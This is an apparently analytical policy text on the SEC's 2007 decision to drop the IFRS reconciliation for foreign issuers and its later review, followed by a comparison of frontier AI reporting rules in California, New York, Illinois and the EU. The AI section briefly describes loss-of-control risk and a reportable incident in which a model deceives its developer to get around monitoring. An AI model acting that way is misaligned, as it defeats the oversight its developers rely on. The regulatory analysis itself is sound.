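Companies could have kept publishing the reconciliation voluntarily, but Kim, Li and Li checked the IFRS filers' reports for 2007 and found that none did. The companies evidently thought it cost more than they would gain. Their choice doesn't show what the reconciliation was worth to investors, because a company pays the whole cost of preparing it, while some of the benefit goes to people comparing the company with its rivals.

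Companies could also have given investors some of the same information in a cheaper form, and Yu found that they did. Yu compared the reports of 90 IFRS filers before and after the change, and matched each company with a foreign one of similar size and industry that didn't use IFRS. After dropping the reconciliation, the average IFRS filer:

- expanded its disclosures on about three topics that the reconciliation had covered
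- added 5.7 pages of notes to its accounts, not counting the reconciliation it had removed
- included 1.3 more types of information in its earnings announcement, out of 26 that Yu looked for.

The increases remained significant after Yu allowed for earlier trends and for changes at the matched companies. But the page counts varied widely, and more than a quarter of the IFRS filers shortened their notes. Companies that made more of their sales in the United States were more likely to add information, and those with mainly American competitors were less likely to. This suggests companies weighed what customers and investors wanted to know against what rivals might learn.

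Some of the extra pages may have had causes unrelated to the SEC. IFRS was still changing, and a new standard can require longer notes from every company that uses IFRS without affecting the others. Yu tried to control for this, but a comparison group of companies that don't use IFRS can't show how large the effect was.

Yu used these results to question Kim, Li and Li's interpretation of their findings. If companies replaced some of the missing information, their shares might have traded normally even though the reconciliation had been useful. Kim, Li and Li had counted press releases to check this possibility. IFRS filers issued an average of 17 in the 90 days after their 2006 report and 15 after the next one, a difference that was not significant. But a company can put more into each announcement without issuing more of them, so the two findings are compatible. Yu also tested whether the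 extra disclosure protected companies from harm in the market, but the results were inconclusive.

Yu's argument suggests that a host regulator may do little harm by dropping a requirement while companies have reasons to volunteer the important information, but could do more harm where companies have less to gain from openness.

### Did companies apply IFRS differently?

The SEC had expected some companies to stop choosing the IFRS options closest to US GAAP. Chen, Deng and colleagues found evidence that some did. After the rule took effect, IFRS filers changed their accounting policies more often than other foreign issuers did.

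A change of policy can make accounts more informative or more flattering. *Foreign private issuers' application of IFRS around the elimination of the 20-F reconciliation requirement* (2013) examined the quality of the resulting figures. It compared foreign private issuers using IFRS with companies that used IFRS but had no US listing. Both groups followed the same standards, but only the issuers had ever had to reconcile. New IFRS rules should have affected both groups, so the comparison controls for them.

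After the change, the US-listed companies' profits depended less on managers' discretionary choices and explained share prices better. This suggests that the reconciliation had unintentionally made IFRS accounts worse. For example, a company might have picked an accounting method that suited its business poorly in order to keep its figures closer to US GAAP.

The study also compared the US-listed IFRS filers with American companies using US GAAP. It found that the two groups' accounts were of similar quality, except that US GAAP earnings reflected bad news faster, relative to good news, than IFRS earnings did. That difference matters most to lenders and other investors who want early warning of losses.

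Lin, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Form 20-F reconciliation help ensure the financial reporting quality...*, measured quality differently, by counting how often companies had to restate their accounts, usually to correct an error. After the change, IFRS filers became less likely to restate than companies that still had to reconcile. The reduction was greater for companies whose auditors specialized in their industry and for those from common law countries, such as Britain.

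Lin and colleagues regard this as support for the SEC's decision, but fewer restatements don't always mean fewer errors. Preparing a second set of figures gives accountants and auditors another chance to notice mistakes in the first, so more errors may go undetected without it. Restatements may also fall because companies no longer have a reconciliation to correct. The result is reassuring mainly because it points in the same direction as the 2013 study, which used a different measure and comparison group.

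Audit fees should show part of the saving. *Eliminating the Form 20-F Reconciliation and Audit Pricing* found that fees fell after the change, though less for companies with industry-specialist auditors, but a 2014 conference abstract with the same title reports that they rose. The published result is more plausible because auditors had less to check, and it agrees with the fee reductions that Chen, Deng and colleagues used in their study. It also gives some support to the SEC's assumption that companies would save on outside work, although it doesn't show whether the SEC's figure of $39,600 per company was right.

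### What American investors did instead

*Liability of foreignness* (2018) reports that American institutions held a smaller share of their international investments in US-listed EU companies after the reconciliation ended. American mutual funds were also more likely to choose companies that were well known internationally or came from countries with strong investor protection. The study concludes that institutions had lost valuable information, and that the extra work of understanding the accounts outweighed the companies' savings.

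These results are the most direct evidence of harm to the investors the SEC protects. They conflict with the findings of Kim, Li and Li, who saw almost no change in the proportion of IFRS filers' shares that institutions held. The two studies measured somewhat different things, however. An institution can keep the same percentage of a company's shares while that investment becomes a smaller part of its portfolio, for example because European shares fall further than others.

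The financial crisis is a serious alternative explanation for the 2018 result. American investors may have moved money out of Europe in 2008 because they worried about European banks and economies. The study controlled for differences between companies and countries, but the requirement ended at the same time for nearly all the EU companies that had been reconciling. This makes it hard to tell whether investors were avoiding IFRS accounts or Europe in general.

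The study also found that institutions did not hold a larger share of companies that had been listed in the United States for longer. Chen and Khurana did find signs of learning, but they measured how long a company had used IFRS. Their measure is probably better, because years of reading a German company's US GAAP figures would not have taught an American investor much about IFRS.

Pinto and Sul (2019), in *Delayed Foreign Filings and Investor Attention*, studied how often investors downloaded Form 20-F. They argued that without the reconciliation, the form mostly repeated what the company had already published at home. They found that the delay between the home-country release and the American filing shortened after the change but remained significant. When the delay was longer, people downloaded the form less often, and the benefits of timely disclosure for trading could disappear.

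*The impact of SEC reporting changes on information acquisition and market dynamics* (Kim, Pinto and Sul, 2025) extends this work with a comparison group. After the reconciliation ended, investors downloaded fewer of the IFRS filers' late 20-Fs and more of the Forms 6-K that contained earnings. The American market also reacted more strongly when these companies announced their earnings at home, particularly if the home country had strong institutions. Prices in the two markets moved together more closely.

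Suppose a French company announces its profit in Paris in February and files Form 20-F in May. Before the change, the May filing gave American investors a US GAAP profit they may not have seen in February. Afterwards, it contained little new financial information, so they had more reason to act on the February announcement.

Whether anyone used the reconciliation had long been debated. Downloads of Form 20-F fell after it was removed, which suggests that at least some readers had opened the form to read it. These readers remained interested in the companies but turned to earlier information from the home market, so they relied more on home-country rules and enforcement. Investors reacted more strongly where institutions were strong, which suggests that they understood this.

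### Why the answers differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Investors can lose a helpful comparison with American companies while spreads stay the same and share prices rise, so it would be a mistake to pick a winner by counting the studies on each side. According to a London School of Economics (LSE) blog post summarizing a 2016 review of research on IFRS adoption, varied research designs also make it hard to explain conflicting findings in that wider field.

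The choice of comparison group also matters. Foreign companies using national standards kept the reconciliation, but many came from Asia and Latin America, where the crisis may have had different effects. IFRS users without a US listing are closer in accounting and location to the companies that lost the requirement, but they have fewer American investors. American companies of similar size faced the same stock market, but never had to file a reconciliation. A result is more convincing if it holds for several of these groups, as the main results did in Kim, Li and Li and in Chen and Khurana.

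Sample size is a harder problem. Only about 140 IFRS filers could drop the reconciliation at first, and data requirements reduced the number further. Kim, Li and Li had complete data on the return that shareholders required for just 32 of them. With so few companies, a real effect can be too small to distinguish from chance.

The published estimates can be converted into approximate 95% ranges, which show the effect sizes the data can't rule out. A positive number means harm.

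| Measure in Kim, Li and Li | Estimated effect of the change | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Price movement caused by a given amount of trading | −21% | −40% to +5% |
| Total cost of buying and selling | +50% | −80% to +1,000% |
| Probability of informed trading | +0.5 points | −1.5 to +2.5 points |
| Return that shareholders required | +0.2 points | about −3 to +3 points |

Both results count as "no significant effect", but they differ in how much they rule out. The first row makes it unlikely that trading began to move prices much more than before. The second is nearly useless, because it is consistent with trading costs falling by four-fifths or rising elevenfold.

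Kim, Li and Li recognized the concern about sample size and calculated the power of their tests, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. They reported power above 80% for six of seven tests and advised caution in interpreting these figures. Caution is warranted because the calculation covered three factors together: whether a company used IFRS, which year it was, and the combination of the two, which measures the rule's effect. Market conditions changed so much between the two years that a test of all three factors was likely to detect something. The reported power is therefore a poor guide to the chance of detecting harm from the rule itself.

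The last row matters most for weighing costs and benefits. A company that earns $1 billion a year for ever is worth $10 billion if investors require a return of 10%. If losing the reconciliation raises that return to 10.01%, the company's value falls by about $10 million. The SEC's estimated saving of $39,600 a year in outside fees is worth only about $400,000 at the same rate. One executive claimed a saving of $25 million a year, which would be worth $250 million, but a rise of about a quarter of a percentage point in the required return would cancel it. Kim, Li and Li's margin of error was three percentage points, so they could not have detected either rise, and they warned that their measure of required returns was unreliable.

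These null results make a large and general loss of liquidity unlikely, but a regulator should not treat them as proof that the change was harmless. The positive share price reaction is stronger evidence that the change benefited the companies' shareholders on average, but the studies of filing dates and institutional holdings do not rule out a loss for some American investors. Any such loss was probably greatest where a company was new to IFRS or its two sets of figures differed widely.

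The SEC could have made the effects easier to measure by starting with large companies, as some commenters had suggested. If it had made smaller companies wait two years, researchers could have compared French companies just above the size cutoff with those just below it during the same crisis. But the smaller companies would have had to prepare reconciliations for two more years, and there might still have been too few companies near the cutoff to detect a modest effect.

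## Reviewing an acceptance after it is granted

The studies of the SEC's 2007 decision mostly cover the first year or two after it took effect. But the decision had no end date, and companies have relied on it ever since. The SEC assumed that the IASB would remain independent and able to write good standards. In its wider concessions to foreign private issuers, the SEC also assumes that most of these companies face meaningful regulation at home. If either assumption stops being true, the SEC has to decide whether to change the rules.

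### Doubts about the IASB's funding

The 2007 rule set conditions for companies' accounts and audit reports but none for the IASB's finances, though the SEC did consider whether the IASB could obtain stable funding and continue as a stand-alone standard setter. Paul Atkins supported the rule as a commissioner and now chairs the SEC. In a speech in Paris on September 10, 2025, he warned that without "full, stable funding" for the IASB, the SEC might need to conduct a "retrospective review" of its 2007 decision, Thomson Reuters reported.

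Atkins was worried about the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). The IFRS Foundation, the IASB's parent body, created the ISSB in 2021 to write standards for reporting on climate change and similar risks. The foundation's trustees must now raise money for both boards. ESG Today's *SEC Chair Warns IFRS Foundation Over Support for International Sustainability Standards Board* reports that Atkins said this must not distract them from funding the IASB. He also objected to using accounting standards as a "backdoor" for political or social agendas.

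The foundation replied that investors had asked for the ISSB, that the two boards had separate funding, and that neither board's standards set requirements for the other's. The foundation was also halfway through a two-year program to cut costs and find long-term funding.

This answered the concern that the ISSB was using the IASB's money, but the IASB could still run short for other reasons. After the trustees met in October 2025, the IFRS Foundation (2025) acknowledged that inflation and funding cuts by some jurisdictions had reduced the real value of public contributions to the IASB. Only slightly more than a quarter of the jurisdictions that require IFRS helped fund the IASB.

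The foundation as a whole had a surplus of £1.7 million in 2025, after a loss of £1.6 million in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Accounting, ESG Body Cuts Costs, Seeks Funding* (2026). Its income fell from £68 million to £66 million, so the improvement came from cutting costs by about £5 million. Cost cuts can balance the budget for a while, but they don't provide the stable income that Atkins asked for.

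In August 2026 the IFRS Foundation's trustees approved a five-year financing plan (IFRS Foundation, 2026). The foundation will seek contributions to the IASB from every jurisdiction that uses IFRS and from companies and others in the capital markets, and it will try to earn more from licensing. Until this income arrives, the IASB can use its reserves. The ISSB, by contrast, had enough funding lined up to carry out its plans through 2031. The trustees also expect to cut each board from 14 members to 10, starting in 2028.

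The IASB therefore had a plan and some savings in late 2026, but not yet a secure income. New contributions from companies and audit firms might make its income steadier but leave it more dependent on people affected by its standards. The SEC's staff worried about this kind of dependence in 2012. The SEC has not brought back the reconciliation, and companies such as Shell and Rio Tinto, which Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies' Accounting Flexibility* gave as examples, still rely on the 2007 decision.

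### When the accepted standard changes

In May 2024 the IASB issued IFRS 19, a standard that the SEC's 2007 decision had in effect accepted in advance. The standard lets some subsidiaries publish shorter notes to their accounts. To qualify, a subsidiary must have no publicly traded securities and must not hold assets for the public the way a bank does. Its parent must also publish full group accounts under IFRS.

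A company with shares listed in New York can't use IFRS 19 for its own accounts, but its SEC filings may include the accounts of a company that does. Suppose a Danish company listed in New York wants to merge with a Swedish subsidiary of an industrial group. Shareholders receive the subsidiary's accounts to help them decide how to vote, but these contain only the shorter notes that IFRS 19 allows. The industrial group's accounts have full notes but combine the subsidiary with the group's other businesses.

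Two senior SEC officials, Gerding and Munter (2024), responded the same month in *Statement on the Application of IFRS 19*. They pointed out that the standard itself requires extra information when readers need it to understand the effect of particular transactions or events. They thought that accounts in an SEC filing would probably need more than the reduced notes, because investors would use them to make decisions. They added that following IFRS is only the minimum under SEC rules, and companies must consider whether investors need more information to avoid being misled.

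The officials could ask companies for more notes without creating an American version of IFRS, because a company that adds notes still complies with the IASB's text. But if the SEC disliked a rule on measuring profit and told companies to use another method in their accounts, those accounts would no longer comply with IFRS as issued by the IASB. The statement has no legal force, so a company that disagrees with it can argue that its shorter notes are enough.

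### Foreign companies with no foreign market

The SEC's staff examined the 967 companies that filed Form 20-F for financial year 2023 and found that many appeared to face no meaningful disclosure rules in their home countries.

In 2003 the largest groups of Form 20-F filers came from Canada and Britain. Twenty years later, the most common place of incorporation was the Cayman Islands, according to the SEC's concept release. The number incorporated there had risen from 13 to 322, including four for which the staff had no trading data. Many of these companies have their head office in mainland China or Hong Kong. The share of all Form 20-F filers with a head office outside their country of incorporation rose from 7% to 48%.

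The staff also found that 55% of the companies with trading data (519 of 943) had at least 99% of their share trading in the United States, up from about 44% in 2014. More than half of the 519 were incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

These changes affect how soon investors hear important news between annual reports. For example, a US company whose largest contract ends early generally has to tell the SEC within four business days. A British company listed in London and New York has no such deadline, but British rules require it to publish important news promptly, and it must then give the same news to the SEC on Form 6-K. A Cayman company listed only in New York has no foreign exchange to report to, and Cayman law appears to require announcements only about a few subjects, such as mergers and bankruptcy. The American exchange's rules may still require an announcement, but the company is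 not subject to the kind of foreign disclosure rule the SEC had expected.

The companies that trade almost entirely in the United States are mostly small. They make up 9.2% of the total market value of Form 20-F filers, and their median value is $86 million, compared with about $1.6 billion for other filers. This limits how much investors could lose. But fewer analysts follow small companies, so their investors depend more on what the companies publish.

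One possible response is to require foreign private issuers to have some trading abroad. The staff estimated how many companies would lose their status under different thresholds:

| Minimum trading outside the US | All companies | Cayman Islands | Ireland | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 519 of 943 | 265 of 318 | 7 of 11 | 8 of 40 |
| 10% | 607 of 943 | 294 of 318 | 9 of 11 | 13 of 40 |

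A trading test would affect most of the Cayman companies, but also most of the Irish ones. It would measure where investors trade, which is only a rough guide to how closely anyone regulates the company. The SEC could instead assess foreign rules directly, which would be more accurate but take more work.

The concept release asked 69 questions and drew more than 90 responses, according to Pryor Cashman's *Foreign Private Issuers Continue to Encounter Rocky Shores in the U.S.* Besides a trading test, the options included requiring a listing on a major foreign exchange and extending mutual recognition to new partner countries.

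### An exemption that Congress withdrew

Since 1935, the SEC had exempted the directors and officers of foreign companies from Section 16 of the Securities Exchange Act. Section 16(a) requires a company's insiders to report how many of its shares they own and when they buy or sell. Investors use these reports to see whether the people running a company are selling their shares.

Congress partly ended the exemption on December 18, 2025, with the Holding Foreign Insiders Accountable Act. The act required directors and officers of foreign private issuers with shares registered under the Exchange Act to start reporting to the SEC on March 18, 2026. But it let the SEC exempt people who faced "substantially similar" requirements under foreign law.

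The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) reported that the SEC adopted its final rules on February 27 without any exemptions but said it was still considering them. The SEC granted the first exemptions on March 5, 13 days before the requirement took effect, so many insiders had to prepare for American filings that they would never make.

The SEC's *Order Granting Directors and Officers of Certain Foreign Private Issuers an Exemption* (2026) covers companies from Canada, Chile, the European Economic Area, South Korea, Switzerland and Britain. The SEC compared each set of foreign rules with Section 16(a) on five points:

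- whether directors and officers, including people who make policy for the company, have to report
- whether they must report all types of shares and derivatives linked to the company
- whether the rules cover every change in ownership that could bring them a profit
- whether the reports show their holdings and trades, and are timely
- whether the public can read the reports online in English.

Canada requires insiders to report on a public database called SEDI. Under the exemption, a director of a Canadian company who reports there doesn't have to file the same information with the SEC. The law firm Bennett Jones noted that Canadian insiders who use SEDI are therefore in the same position as they were before the act (Loxley (2026), in *Canadian Foreign Private Issuers Remain Exempt From US Insider Reporting Requirements*).

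The SEC attached two conditions. First, the foreign rules must require the insider to report. If American rules count a company's controller as an officer but Canadian rules don't require the controller to report, the controller must file with the SEC. Second, an English version of each report must be available within two business days of its publication, on the company's website if necessary.

The company must also be incorporated in a listed jurisdiction and subject to one of the listed sets of rules, though the two need not belong to the same country. This produces some surprising results:

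| Company | Do its insiders report under listed foreign rules? | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian, listed in Toronto and New York | Yes, in Canada | Yes |
| Canadian, listed in Frankfurt and New York | Yes, under EU rules | Yes |
| Irish, listed only in New York | No, because the EU rules apply to securities traded in Europe | No |
| Cayman, listed in London and New York | Yes, in Britain | No, because of where it is incorporated |

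Under this test, unlike the foreign private issuer definition, the SEC doesn't assume that a company faces rules at home just because it is foreign. The Irish company shows the advantage of this. The treatment of the Cayman company is harder to justify, since its directors file the same British reports as a British company's directors.

The SEC's five criteria cover what the rules require but not how well the foreign regulator enforces them. This omission is significant because investors cannot easily tell when an insider has failed to file a report.

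On May 20 the SEC extended its exemptive relief to Australia, India and Singapore, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Expands Exemptive Relief to Additional Foreign Private Issuer Jurisdictions* (2026). Neither this order nor the earlier one covers companies incorporated in the Cayman Islands or Israel, the two most common places of incorporation among Form 20-F filers.

### Making an acceptance easier to change

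The March 2026 order lets foreign governments see what could end the exemption. The SEC can reconsider the exemption if they change their rules so much that the rules are no longer substantially similar to Section 16(a). If Canada closed SEDI to the public, for example, its rules would fail one of the five criteria. Minor revisions don't affect the exemption, because it also covers new rules that are materially the same as the old ones.

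The IASB has no comparable guide to what the SEC expects of its finances. "Full, stable funding" could mean a balanced budget, a year's reserves or long-term commitments from most of the jurisdictions that use IFRS. The SEC could choose and publish a measure. A shortfall should lead to a review rather than automatic withdrawal, since a government might pay late one year.

Regular reviews are more useful for changes that happen slowly. Before 2025, the SEC last broadly reviewed its rules for foreign private issuers in 2008. An annual count of filers by where they were incorporated and traded would have taken little work and could have revealed the shift to the Cayman Islands much earlier. The regulator also needs to decide at the start what data to collect, because a scheduled review can still lead to a bad decision if the data is missing. In 1993, the SEC had to decide on the Canadian reconciliation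 without cost data.

Withdrawal becomes more disruptive the longer companies rely on an acceptance. Suppose the SEC decided in 2027 to restore the reconciliation for financial years starting in January 2028. A company's annual report for 2028 would usually also contain income statements for 2026 and 2027. Unless the SEC exempted those years, the company would have to work out US GAAP figures for both, even though 2026 had ended before the decision. It might also have to re-examine old write-downs, because IFRS lets companies reverse some that US GAAP makes permanent. Companies that listed after 2007 may never have prepared a reconciliation, and the others may have lost the staff who knew how. Exempting the earlier years would avoid the worst of this work.

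Losing foreign private issuer status would be even more disruptive. A Dutch company with 8% of its trading in Amsterdam would fail a test requiring at least 10% foreign trading. It would have to replace IFRS with US GAAP in its SEC filings and start reporting every quarter. If its foreign trading rose to 11% the next year, it could qualify again. Averaging trading over several years, and giving companies time to adjust after they fail, would prevent such reversals.

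Withdrawing IFRS acceptance would also require companies to prepare the reconciliations, though it is mainly governments and the foundation's trustees who could fix the problem, because they control most of the IASB's funding. Companies might press their governments to contribute, or governments might see less reason to pay for a standard that the United States no longer fully accepted.

As long as the standards remain sound, threatening a review is therefore probably more useful than withdrawing the acceptance. The trustees discussed the SEC's feedback six weeks after Atkins's speech and approved the financing plan within a year. But the program that led to the plan had already begun in 2024, so it is unclear how much the warning contributed.

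## What frontier AI developers must report in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish two main documents: a framework explaining how they manage serious risks in general, and a transparency report on each new model. The EU's Code of Practice asks for a similar framework and a Model Report. Developers send these to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Before accepting another authority's report, a regulator would first have to compare what the documents must contain.

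### One template in three states

California went first when its governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before.

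Only large frontier developers have to write a framework. It must cover ten topics, including:

- how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- what safeguards it applies if they could
- how it uses outside evaluators
- how it protects unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, from theft
- how it manages risks from using its models inside the company.

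The developer must follow its framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish the transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

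A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
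- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition probably excludes an attack on a power grid in which a hacker directs a model step by step, because a human is supervising the model.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. Most types of reportable incident involve actual harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

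New York and Illinois use the same core template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's governor signed an early version of the state's law in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027.

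New York's law differs from California's in some small ways that could matter. California requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they "approach" each topic, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. A brief framework might satisfy California but not New York. New York also gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Its new office for frontier AI can add reporting requirements by regulation, so the two states' rules could diverge further without either legislature passing another law.

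Illinois's governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. Its framework requirement starts in January 2028. The act also requires developers to make the summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable and to have a yearly outside audit.

Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites, so they can use one text for all three states without any state's permission, as long as it contains everything the three state laws require. All three laws also let a developer include the transparency report in a larger document, such as the system card that many developers already publish with a new model.

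### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale, or "systemic", risks from those models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signing it is optional, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. The Act's requirements for these models have applied to new releases since August 2025, and the Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

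The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations can therefore need a Model Report in Europe but no report in the three states. The Act has no revenue test, though the Code allows simpler compliance for smaller companies. If a company with $200 million in revenue trains a model above both thresholds, it must give California only the basic facts and any incident reports, but it must assess systemic risks for the EU.

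Every signatory to the Code must consider four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The state laws don't mention manipulation. A model that made fake grassroots campaigns cheap to run could distort an election without injuring anyone or damaging property, so only the EU would require developers to assess that risk. The EU's cyberattack category also includes attacks that humans direct.

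The EU framework has much of the same content as the American one, but the developer must also divide risks into tiers, explain which levels it considers acceptable, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The developer must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. In the three states, it can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the published version if it describes what it removed and why.

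The Model Report is much more detailed than a transparency report. In it, the developer must describe the model, document its risk assessment and justify its decision that the remaining risks are acceptable. The developer must also identify foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

Suppose a developer has a model attempt 40 simulated break-ins to computer networks, and the model succeeds in 12. In California, the developer might publish two sentences that state the result and conclude that the model is below the developer's risk threshold. In the Model Report, the developer would have to explain how it ran the tests, include samples of what the model did, and say why it considers the risk acceptable. Someone could write the Californian summary from the Model Report, but the summary would not contain enough information to do the reverse.

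### The requirements side by side

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Presumed above 10²⁵ | Same in the states, wider in the EU |
| Revenue test for main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None | Only in the states |
| Risks | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control | As California | As California | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Close, but manipulation only in the EU |
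| Framework | Ten topics | Ten topics, "in detail" | Ten topics, from 2028 | Similar topics, plus risk tiers and forecasts | Close, but forecasts only in the EU |
| Report on each model | Summaries of risk assessments and results | As California | As California, machine-readable | Full assessment and reasons for release | Close in the states, more detailed in the EU |
| Due date of that report | By release | By release | By release | Usually by release | Close |
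| Main reader | The public | The public | The public | The AI Office | Same in the states, different in the EU |
| Summaries on internal use | Usually every three months | As California | As California | No equivalent | Only in the states |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Same in New York and Illinois |
| Statement of owners and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year | No equivalent | Only in New York and Illinois |
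| Outside checks | Disclose any outside evaluators' role | As California | As California, plus a yearly audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Audit only in Illinois, required evaluation only in the EU |
| False statements | Banned, except reasonable statements made in good faith | As California | As California | Fines for misleading answers to the Commission | Same in the states |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | As New York | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher | Same in New York and Illinois |

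The entries for incident reports are similar, but the three states and the EU define an incident differently. If thieves steal a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft alone is not a critical safety incident in the three states, but under the EU Code it can be a serious cybersecurity breach that the developer must report within five days.

### Audits, evaluations and penalties

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may insist on showing them only on its own premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's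 emergency management agency and attorney general are also entitled only to the redacted version.

The Illinois audit examines whether the developer met the law's requirements, including whether it followed its own framework, but doesn't have to establish whether the model is safe. If the framework commits the developer to three cyberattack tests, the auditor can confirm that the developer ran all three but doesn't have to judge whether they were the right tests. The EU Code calls for independent evaluators to test the model itself, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. An Illinois audit and an EU evaluation therefore couldn't replace each other.

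All three states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. A developer that hides a dangerous test result breaks the law. The ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, even if they relied on a flawed test. It applies to every frontier developer, but only large ones can be fined for breaking it, and only the state attorney general can seek the fines.

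The Code has no comparable ban, but the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives misleading information in response to a formal request. A false Model Report might also be evidence that the developer failed to assess its model's risks properly. For a company with $20 billion in worldwide revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

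### One document for California and the EU

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as both its full framework under California law and the public summary of its EU framework. The EU's AI Office still receives the complete EU framework separately.

OpenAI made the text fit both laws mainly by combining their requirements. The text uses "systemic risk" to mean both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. It covers all four of the EU's risk categories and includes thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage. OpenAI promises to record the reasons for any material change in a changelog, as the EU requires, and publish them within 30 days of the change, as California requires.

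OpenAI also treats the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document, and separately promises to publish details of its assessments in system cards. Publishing a complete Model Report with California's basic facts added would probably satisfy California, but publishing only a summary for California would not satisfy the EU's AI Office.

Some parts of the framework apply only in the EU. OpenAI promises to decide at least every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models, but only those subject to the AI Act. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the Code. The section on harmful manipulation describes OpenAI's approach as exploratory and, unlike the sections on the other three risks, has no detailed tiers.

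The framework doesn't name New York, whose law had not yet taken effect, or Illinois, whose governor had not yet signed its law. It may already cover most of what the two laws require, but OpenAI would need to check whether it is detailed enough for New York. The company also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Writing one document for several regulators has therefore reduced repetition, but OpenAI still has more than one framework.

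### When a federal rule can replace a state one

The three state laws already contain a limited form of acceptance. They let developers meet some state requirements by following a federal standard, under what the law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* calls interoperability provisions. In California, the process works as follows:

1. The Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its rules on incident reporting must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
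2. A developer tells the office that it intends to follow the federal standard.
3. California treats the developer as complying with its incident reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also breaks California law.

The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration. The office must also revoke the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

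The fourth step can make a developer's obligations under state law stricter. Suppose the federal deadline for reporting an incident is 48 hours, and a developer that has chosen the federal standard reports on the tenth day. The report would have been on time under California's 15-day rule, but the developer has violated state law by missing the federal deadline. Without this step, a developer could choose the federal standard, ignore it and escape California's penalties. This would be a particular problem with federal guidance, which may carry no penalty of its own. The SEC took a similar approach in the MJDS when it adopted the Canadian disclosure requirements as its own.

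New York's clause is almost identical, but the developer must send the state a copy of each federal incident report at the same time. New York therefore still receives the information when it accepts a federal standard in place of its own rules. California accepts a federal standard even if the developer sends the state nothing.

Illinois goes further by letting a qualifying federal standard replace its whole Act, including the framework and audit requirements. To qualify, the federal standard must require outside audits at least substantially equivalent to the Act's and address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways. Illinois also instructs its agency to designate at least one standard that meets these conditions, while California and New York only allow their agencies to designate one.

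The same federal rule could have different effects in each state, as these imaginary examples show:

| Federal rule | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports within 10 days | Could replace incident reporting | Probably too slow | No effect |
| Incident reports within 48 hours | Could replace incident reporting | Could replace incident reporting | No effect without audits |
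| Incident reports within 48 hours, risk assessments and yearly audits | Could replace incident reporting | Could replace incident reporting | Could replace the whole Act |

Illinois's conditions don't explicitly require the federal standard to make developers publish anything. If developers sent their risk assessments to a federal agency in confidence, Illinois would have the difficult task of deciding whether that was substantially equivalent to its own law, which relies largely on public reports.

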